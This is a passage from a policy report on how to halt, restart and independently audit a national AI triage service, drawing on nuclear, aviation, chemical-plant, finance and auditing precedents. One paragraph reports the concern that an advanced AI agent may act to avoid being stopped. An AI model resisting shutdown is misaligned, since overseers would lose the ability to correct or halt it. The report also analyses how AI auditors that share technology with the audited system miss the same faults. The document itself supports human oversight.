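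Critics doubt that the NRC is still independent. Nilsen (2026) reported in CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that an executive order had given the White House budget office power to review the agency's safety rules. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to the Fukushima plant in Japan, where "self-inspections" overlooked safety problems before the 2011 disaster. An NRC official replied that the inspections "don't yield a lot of safety benefit". But few findings could mean either that the plants are safe or that operators take care because they expect inspectors. A health service would face the same ambiguity if its auditor reported nothing for three years.

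### Aviation

Airlines may not fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. The manufacturer shows how the design meets each requirement, and the regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews the evidence. The regulator leaves some of the certification work to the manufacturer's own staff. More severe potential failures require more checking. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and someone other than the person who did the work must verify 30 of them. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, it sets 26 objectives, 2 of which need this independent verification.

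After certification, the FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, which it issues when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The directive sets out the required inspection or repair and the deadline, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply. A fault found in one aircraft therefore leads to a check of every aircraft that might share it.

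If the danger is urgent enough, the directive or a separate emergency order grounds the fleet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how regulators halt dangerous systems, describes these as administrative orders that take effect at once and that courts review only afterwards. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX this way in 2019, before anyone had established the cause of its two crashes. It had also grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly the 787 again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, which took about three months, while the accident investigation was still going on. Perez points out that the return to service required proof that the risk was gone, but not a full account of the cause.

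Aviation also depends on people reporting what went wrong. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites EU law that requires safety occurrences to be reported and arranges for companies and authorities to share the reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to add two aviation principles to the AI Act's incident reporting: keeping reports separate from liability, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes, and having an independent authority investigate. Both seem well suited to health care, where a nurse who notices a pattern of bad AI advice may also have followed it.

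Even in aviation, a well-regulated industry, people often fail to stop when they should. A pilot whose approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, is supposed to abandon the landing and go around. Perez, citing a Flight Safety Foundation study, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Pilots have the authority, training and controls to go around, but presumably they don't feel that the particular approach is dangerous, since most such landings end well.

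It is unclear how much of aviation's certification method would work for AI. DO-178C relies on tracing code to written requirements, and no part of a neural network corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a heart attack". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) acknowledges that existing frameworks fail for AI systems. It argues that aviation's rules could still govern the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, for example by stating the context in which a specification is valid. This modest proposal is probably right, but a complete specification does not show that the system follows it.

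### Process plants

In Britain and the EU, operators of the most hazardous refineries, chemical works and other process plants must submit a safety report. This is a form of safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular plant is safe enough to run in its setting. The operator identifies the major accidents that could happen and shows why its protections are adequate. It must review the report at least every five years. The regulator assesses the report and inspects the plant, and in Britain it charges the operator for this work.

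The safety case puts the burden of proof on the plant's operator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar proposal for AI, affirmative safety, under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. A safety case also covers the operator's staffing, procedures and emergency plans, which an assessment of the product alone would miss.

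#### How independent the assessor must be

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, separate from the normal controls. Its sensors, logic and valves bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, grades such protections into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Higher levels require greater reliability and a more independent assessor.

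| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | A person who did not do the work |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | An independent person, or a separate department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A separate department, or a separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A separate organisation |

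Where the table gives two options, the more independent one suits new or complex designs, or teams with little experience of such designs. The figures are for protections that act only occasionally. Protections that operate continuously are rated on a separate scale, based on failures per hour.

The table sets an oddly low standard for triage. If a missed emergency counts as a failure on demand, the invented service's miss rates before and after the faulty update (5% and 8%) both fall within SIL 1, the least demanding level. A colleague of the developers could therefore assess the system. The scale is also too coarse to register the increase caused by the fault.

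However, IEC 61508 has a second scale, based on consequences, for safety work other than designing the protective system, such as analysing hazards and planning operation. If a failure could kill several people, the assessor must come from at least a separate department, or from a separate organisation if the design is new or complex. If a failure could kill very many, the assessor must come from a separate organisation. A national triage service based on a large AI model would need an outside assessor under this scale. Consequences are the better guide for triage, because a low reliability target does not justify a weaker check.

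#### Why a plant must stop in order

Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the accident the operator wants to prevent. The equipment may hold hot material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Without cooling or stirring, the reaction can run out of control and release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. The plant also has several layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm, the safety instrumented system shuts the process down automatically if that fails, and relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if the shutdown fails too. In a common design, valves move to their safe positions if they lose power or a signal.

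Each layer works only if a person or device recognises the danger. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the pipework. According to Perez, who draws on the official investigation, staff attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The pipes actually held liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Safety systems can also be attacked. In 2017 investigators found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

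Authority to stop a plant is divided between its staff and public authorities. US federal rules make qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Public authorities have stronger powers under some laws than others. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to do so. In the EU, member states must prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

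### Finance

Stock exchanges handle orders too fast for people to check one by one, so much of the protection in finance is automatic. Since 2011 the US Market Access Rule has required brokers to screen orders before they reach an exchange. These controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker runs the controls itself and reviews them every year, and its chief executive certifies them. In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must also have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

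Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading on all US stock exchanges when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed on schedule each time.

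A badly chosen threshold can make a panic worse. China introduced circuit breakers at 5% and 7% in January 2016. The thresholds were so close together that investors had reason to sell after the first halt, before the second. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme.

#### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock brokers, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers.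 Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages and misses one of the eight servers |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | An internal system starts to send staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled"; it sends 97 before the market opens, but Knight has not set these emails up as alerts and nobody acts on them |
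| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Seven servers handle the new orders correctly, but the eighth runs the old code, which keeps sending orders after it has bought or sold enough |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which makes the old code run there too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The router stops, after more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

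Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the router ran. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion more. The account holding these positions had a limit of $2 million, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to any control that could block an order. Within days, the firm needed outside investors to rescue it, and the SEC later fined it $12 million in the first case under the Market Access Rule.

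Knight's case is the closest in these industries to the faulty update in the invented triage service. In both, a routine release changes the behaviour of a system that looks healthy from outside. The case also casts doubt on the usual remedy of returning to the previous version, because Knight's staff tried something like that and spread the fault from one server to eight. A return to an earlier version is safe only if someone has tested it in the current system.

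### The regimes compared

The table compares the four industries with a typical AI triage service today. Practice varies between countries, and the entries for nuclear power, aviation and finance mainly follow American rules.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Process plants | Finance | AI triage today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Resident and visiting inspectors | Regulator, with some work left to the manufacturer | Assessors of graded independence; regulator | The firm itself; regulators examine it | The developer; an outside body for some medical devices |
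| Who appoints and pays the checker | NRC appoints; plants pay through fees | State appoints and largely pays its inspectors; manufacturer pays its own staff | Operator hires assessors; state appoints inspectors, whose time British operators pay for | Firm appoints and pays its own staff; industry fees fund much of the outside supervision | Developer chooses and pays any outside assessor |
| What triggers a stop | A breached limit, or a repair not made in time | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | A measurement past its threshold, or an operator's judgement | A preset order limit, or an index fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Often nothing fixed in advance |
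| Who may order it | Automatic systems, plant operators, NRC | Regulator for a fleet; pilot for a landing | Automatic systems, qualified operators; regulator or court | Automatic systems, the firm, the exchange, the SEC | Developer or operator; regulator within its powers |
| What replaces the service | Other power stations | Other aircraft, later flights | Stocks and other suppliers | Nothing; orders wait | Telephone lines and clinics, if they have staff |
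| What permits restart | NRC approval after a breached safety limit; otherwise a completed repair | An approved correction on each aircraft | Checks under written procedures; regulator's consent if it closed the plant | The clock for a market halt; the firm's own decision after a fault | Usually the developer's or operator's own decision |

The AI triage column is weakest on stopping and restarting. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including laws, standards and company policies, and found that only seven had binding requirements to be able to stop a system. None fully explained when operation may resume. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leads to a safe state, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

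Perez also had two AI models independently classify reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nothing had stopped the system. For informational harms, which would include bad medical advice, someone usually had the technical means to intervene but lacked clear authority. The percentage is only a rough guide because the incidents are reported cases, not a representative sample.

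### Where the analogy is weak

Researchers who recommend these models mostly accept that the fit with AI is imperfect. *Beyond Training* agrees with an earlier review that each precedent offers only partial lessons. For national triage, the main difficulties are detecting the fault, keeping up with software changes and replacing the service during a halt.

A reactor's pressure and a share index can be read within seconds. When a triage system misses an emergency, the patient closes the app and the software records a normal conversation. The error appears hours later, perhaps at a hospital that does not know what advice the patient received. The staff at La Porte and at Knight misread or ignored the warnings they had, but the staff of a triage service get no immediate warning of a missed emergency. A health service has to follow up patients to measure the miss rate, and until it does, it can't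 tell whether the rate has exceeded a safety limit.

The right measure for an AI system is also more contested than an airworthiness standard or the outcome measured in a clinical trial, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* observes. The argument over how to score ChatGPT Health is an example. Nuclear operators and the NRC rarely argue about how to read a pressure gauge, though they may argue about where to set the pressure limit.

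The second difficulty is the pace of software changes. A developer that updates its triage product every week releases 52 versions a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Standards also go out of date. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose underlying models and ways of interacting with users changed completely in less than a year. It proposes a permanent board to keep audit standards current, and notes that nuclear power, aviation, accounting and drug safety all have an independent body of this kind. Such a board could keep audit methods up to date, but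 it could hardly examine every weekly release of every product.

Frequent updates also have an advantage, because a developer can repair every copy of a program overnight. Perez notes that when the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the company corrected them with a software update and every car stayed on the road. An airline can't modify its fleet's batteries that way. In triage, a quick correction may be better than a halt, provided someone tests it first.

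The third and most serious difficulty is that stopping a triage service can endanger its patients. Passengers on a grounded aircraft are delayed but safe, and when a reactor shuts down, other power stations usually make up the supply. The invented service receives about 83 emergencies an hour, and if it stopped, each of those people would need an answer from someone else straight away. In this respect, triage is more like the chemical plant, where an abrupt stop is dangerous, than the aircraft.

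Railways have an arrangement that fits better. On current British trains, Perez explains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations the train keeps moving, and the driver can take it to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But passengers need to know that somebody has responded. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground. They saw no reaction, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. Patients whose triage app stops without explanation may also act on their own, by flooding the emergency number with calls or giving up.

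A triage service can also lose its AI system because of a decision unrelated to its patients. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models on national security grounds. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July. A triage product built on one of those models would have stopped or switched to another model, even if its medical advice had been faultless. Aviation has a partial parallel, since a directive on one engine can ground several types of aircraft that use it, but airlines can expect the reason to be safety.

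The difference Perez emphasizes most is that an advanced AI agent may act to avoid being stopped. This matters less for triage as it works now, because a system that only exchanges messages with patients has few ways to resist. Conventional software carries its messages, and an operator can cut that connection. The concern would grow if the system could book ambulances, alter records or start other programs.

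### Which rules to borrow

Nuclear power's timed conditions would transfer to triage almost unchanged. Suppose the invented service stops receiving the hospital data that would reveal a rise in its miss rate. The AI system may still be working perfectly, so an immediate pause would be an overreaction, but it would be reckless to continue indefinitely with no way of knowing. The operator could have 24 hours to restore the data, with no software updates in the meantime. If it failed to do so, it would have to move the system to a more restricted mode. If a fault like the invented one were present, the 24 hours would lead to 60 additional missed emergencies, so the period should not be much longer. As with the diesel generators, a partial repair should not restart the 24 hours.

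As with an airworthiness directive, a serious fault found at one site should oblige every operator of the same version to check for it by a set date. This requires a register of who runs which version, which aviation has and health care mostly lacks. Knight's experience supports a simpler rule that any limit a triage service adopts must be connected to something that acts on it, such as a program that blocks an update or a named person who is alerted by phone.

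Restarting a triage system after the most serious faults should require outside approval, as the NRC requires for reactors after a breach of a safety limit. An organisation under pressure to resume should not be the only judge of whether it is ready. For smaller faults, outside approval would probably not be worth the delay.

Other rules need changes to suit AI. A certificate for triage software should name the version and the conditions of use, and expire when either changes materially. Requiring a full assessment for every weekly update would be unworkable, so minor updates would need a short standard test and only larger ones a new audit. Resident inspectors would learn little from being near the servers. Their equivalent is an auditor who has continuous access to logs and patient outcomes, rotates after a few years, and cannot be dismissed by the developer. Manheim and colleagues find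 a precedent in finance, where outside auditors get extensive internal access while the company's information stays confidential.

The kill switch needs to become a sequenced shutdown. The operator would first stop new conversations, then pass unfinished ones to a nurse, and then deal with anything the system had already started, such as promised calls and referrals. The operator would also have to know what else depends on the system. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, and Perez recounts how the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A triage system might also maintain the list nurses use to call patients back, and switching it off would then mean those patients weren't called.

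A fixed-length halt does not suit an AI triage service. A 15-minute pause can help a stock market because investors use the time to reconsider, but a faulty update will still be faulty when the pause ends. The service should resume only when someone has shown that the fault is gone.

The other is grounding a fleet after a couple of incidents. This works in aviation because serious incidents are so rare that two close together are strong evidence of a fault. The invented triage service misses 100 emergencies a day when it is working normally, or about one every 14 minutes. A rule that stopped it after two missed emergencies would shut it down after about half an hour, so the trigger has to be a change in the rate of missed emergencies.

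## Choosing an auditor who is independent

An auditor with full access to a triage service's logs and patient outcomes can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer pays the auditor, employs the auditor's former colleagues or supplies incomplete data. A safeguard against one of these problems often doesn't address the others.

### Kinds of independence

Financial independence means the auditor's income does not depend on what it finds. An audit firm is not financially independent if it hopes to win next year's contract or sell the developer consulting work. Organisational independence means the auditor does not answer to anyone responsible for the system. IEC 61508 defines levels of organisational independence, from a colleague who did not do the work to a separate organisation.

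Personal independence requires that the people doing the audit have no shares in the developer, no recent job there and no prospect of one. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

Independence of evidence means that the auditor can establish the facts without relying on the developer's logs, test data or models. People easily overlook it because an auditor can be honest and still lack it. If the developer of the invented triage service exported its conversation log without the conversations that patients abandoned, even an honest auditor would calculate the wrong miss rate.

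### Grading an audit's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence instead of treating it as something an auditor either has or lacks. The scheme is designed for AI agents, which use software tools and act with little supervision, but it also suits a triage app whose advice reaches patients without a clinician's approval. Each audit gets three grades, each from 0 to 3.

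| Grade | Control of the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators review it | The auditor's AI tools use the same model, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | A different version of the model, with other parts in common | Logs that the company running the system could alter |
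| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited body hires and pays | A different model family from a different vendor | Signed logs, with a digital fingerprint held elsewhere so that later changes show |
| 3 | An outside party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI components in common, and checks that others can repeat without the audited body | Logs that also carry technical proof of which software produced them |

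The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three component grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A developer who controls the auditor can get a false report signed, and altered logs can mislead an honest auditor.

Suppose the developer of the invented service hires a consultancy. The consultancy uses logs that the developer exports to review conversations with an AI tool built on an older version of the triage model. It receives grades of 2 for control, 1 for technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 1. If a regulator appointed and paid it instead, its control grade would rise to 3, but its overall grade would still be 1.

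The other two grades need different remedies. Clinicians could reread the conversations, since they share no software with the system, though they may find the same cases difficult. For the evidence, the service could sign each record and lodge the log's fingerprint with an outside body. Even a secure log may be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state which population it covers, what it leaves out and why. Hospital records offer a further check that the developer does not control. If hospitals keep treating patients who used the app but do not appear in its log, the log is incomplete.

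#### Why shared technology matters

Two AI systems that share parts tend to miss the same things. If a triage system and an AI checker each miss a share *p* of emergencies, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). After the faulty update, the invented triage system misses 8% of its 2,000 daily emergencies, and the table assumes the checker would also miss 8%.

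| Correlation between their misses | Emergencies a day that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 13 |
| 0.44 | 78 |
| 1 (identical) | 160 |

The middle value comes from Ghanem and Al-Bander's reading of a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. The judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to triage. Adding checkers with the same weakness helps little, and at a correlation of 0.5, even a large number of them provides no more information than two independent checkers.

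Ghanem and Al-Bander also model how often an audit would find a fault that the system itself had missed. For the hardest of four kinds of fault, an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family would find the fault 8.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for an in-house team with unrelated technology and secure logs. These figures follow from values the authors chose, not from measurements of real audits, and other values would change the size of the gap.

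For safety-critical systems, they suggest minimum grades of 3 for control, 2 for technology and 3 for evidence, but they call these placeholders. In their model, an audit that just meets these minimums does slightly worse (50.9%) than the in-house team, which doesn't meet them. A regulator should therefore ask for all three grades, because the lowest grade alone leaves out too much.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

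The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid.

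The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

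The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers kept about half under the old rules as a control group and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
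- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Under the new rules, false passes were about 80% less common. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

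In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the main problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. Earlier psychological research, by contrast, had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without the repeat readings, for example, a plant could still have bribed a well-paid auditor. The results may also not fully apply to triage, because two doctors may disagree about whether a conversation described an emergency, whereas a second technician can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Repeat checks of triage audits would need agreed scoring rules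 and some allowance for honest disagreement.

### Where outside checks have failed

#### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. Its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP used a different silicone gel from the one in its approved design. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it.

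TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP in November 2004 and examined its purchasing department, but the fraud continued until French health inspectors uncovered it in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV* reports that an estimated 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants and that the French medicines agency had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures.

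TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP systematically hid the other gel, and that its own role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. French criminal courts did find that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The Cour de cassation held that the mismatch between gel and implants was such evidence and justified an unannounced visit.

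DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that an appeal court had ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each in compensation to more than 13,000 women. In 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned part of that ruling and sent the case to another court in Lyon, because the appeal court had blamed the company for a period before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

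These rulings concern what the auditors failed to check, not whether their fee influenced them. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies the top grade for control, which seems too generous. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, so the grade should be 2 by the scheme's own definition. The weak evidence was a bigger problem, and simple arithmetic would have fixed it. Similarly, a triage auditor can compare the number of conversations in the developer's log with the number of sessions that the operator's own app recorded.

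#### Boeing's authorised employees

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on its aircraft. The FAA authorises some manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than a visiting inspector could, and the arrangement spares the FAA from hiring many more engineers. But Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

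The FAA also relied on Boeing for evidence. The MAX's new flight-control software could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A law passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and forbids managers to interfere with them, but Boeing still pays their salaries.

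A health service would be copying this arrangement if it let the developer's own clinicians approve each update. This could be acceptable for minor updates if the regulator approved the clinicians and someone else rechecked a sample of their decisions, but it would not replace an independent audit.

#### New York's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has a more basic weakness, because employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so employers that use the same product in different ways can have different duties. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* explains that employers are exempt if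 human managers play the predominant role.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool was exempt. Nearly all the published audits reported results above 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a hiring process with a result below that may be discriminatory. Employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

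Employers usually lease hiring tools, so the auditors they hire rarely have direct access to the vendor's software and training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises official guidance that appears to combine data from different jobs and employers, which can hide bias in any one of them. Similarly, a national miss rate could hide bad advice to one group of patients.

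Public enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

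The regulator should decide which triage systems need an audit and publish the list, so that a missing audit is a visible breach. If operators made that decision, some would argue that their app doesn't need an audit because it only supports a nurse's decision, even if the nurse had only ten seconds to make it.

### Who appoints the auditor, and who pays

Neither the developer nor the operator should choose the auditor, because the audit examines both. The regulator could pick one at random from the accredited auditors who have no conflict of interest. With only three or four qualified firms, random selection would be less useful than in Gujarat, but the developer still couldn't choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement for the same purpose.

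The audited company usually pays the auditor. This arrangement costs the taxpayer nothing, charges the business that creates the risk, and can expand quickly as demand grows. But as Gujarat showed, an auditor who depends on the client for future work has a reason to be lenient, and competition can push the price below the cost of doing the job. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently.

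When auditors are paid from a pool funded by a levy, companies do not pay their own auditors directly, but the industry still covers the cost. If an audit of the hypothetical triage service cost £2 million a year, a levy of 11p on each of its roughly 18 million annual contacts would pay for it. However, somebody has to set the levy and the fees, and companies will lobby to keep both low. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for their fund themselves, so the experiment supports central payment but did not test whether an industry would accept a levy.

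A public auditor has no client to please and can have legal powers to demand evidence. But its budget depends on politicians, as the recent cut in US nuclear inspections shows, and it may struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer. New York's experience shows that a public body can also lack the skill or the will to check properly. Where the state runs the health service, an auditor who reports to the same minister as the operator is not independent of the operator, even if the auditor has no commercial interests.

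A levy-funded pool seems the best choice for national triage, with the regulator assigning private auditors and a public body rechecking a sample of their work. Fees must be high enough to pay for a thorough audit. In Gujarat, the flat fee was almost twice what control plants reported paying, and the repeat readings cost extra. In a single-buyer health service, taxpayers would probably end up paying the levy anyway through higher contract prices.

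### How long the term runs

A long term lets the auditor learn how the service works, while a short one gives personal loyalties less time to form. Practice varies in other fields. Resident nuclear inspectors in the US can stay at a plant for up to seven years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring American companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of its 2002 reform of corporate auditing.

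Rotation alone is weak protection. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of the control group's audits contained false passes. This happened because an auditor who lost one plant still wanted a lenient reputation with the next. For the invented service, a single four-year term with no renewal would be reasonable, since the auditor would see many updates and have no renewal to compete for. Only the regulator should be able to end the term early, and only for stated reasons such as poor work or an undisclosed conflict.

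### Who sees the report

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. For a triage service, the regulator and the operator should always get the full report at the same time as the developer. If the developer received it first and controlled its release, bad news could take months to reach the people who can act on it.

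The public summary should go into a central register. New York has no such register, and employers post audits on their own websites. Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) report that it was very difficult to find and extract information from the 116 audits known to be public by early November 2024. Researchers, journalists and other health services would read the summary, though patients rarely will, and some of those services may run the same software.

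### Who accredits the auditor

The standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it covers impartiality but not shared technology or whether someone could have altered the evidence. The standard is a useful minimum for triage auditors, but a firm could meet it without ever measuring a miss rate.

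Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialist subjects. An auditor of a triage system, for example, would need an endorsement in emergency medicine. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

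The accrediting body should recheck finished audits as well as checking auditors' qualifications, since the firms that filed false readings in Gujarat all held certificates. It should also examine the auditors' AI tools. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

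### Whether enough people can do this work

Few people understand emergency medicine, statistics and large AI models well enough to audit a national triage service. A strict independence rule might lead to long waits for an audit, or to hurried audits by people who lack the skills. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK sold some form of AI assurance and employed about 12,600 people, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. Many of those employees would not be qualified to audit a triage service.

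However, only systems in the strictest tier need this kind of audit. If a country had 20 of them and each required a team of eight, it would need 160 people. No one person needs every skill, because an emergency doctor, a statistician and a software engineer can work together. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia for this reason. Pay also affects the supply of auditors. When the Gujarat researchers offered fees that covered the cost of the work, certified auditors offered more capacity than the experiment could use.

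Plans to train auditors are at an early stage. The British government has published a roadmap for making third-party AI assurance a profession. It plans to introduce a code of ethics and a skills framework before any formal certification. This will probably help in a few years, but NHS England plans to finish its triage rollout by April 2028. Health services could start sooner by seconding emergency clinicians to audit teams and paying for their training.

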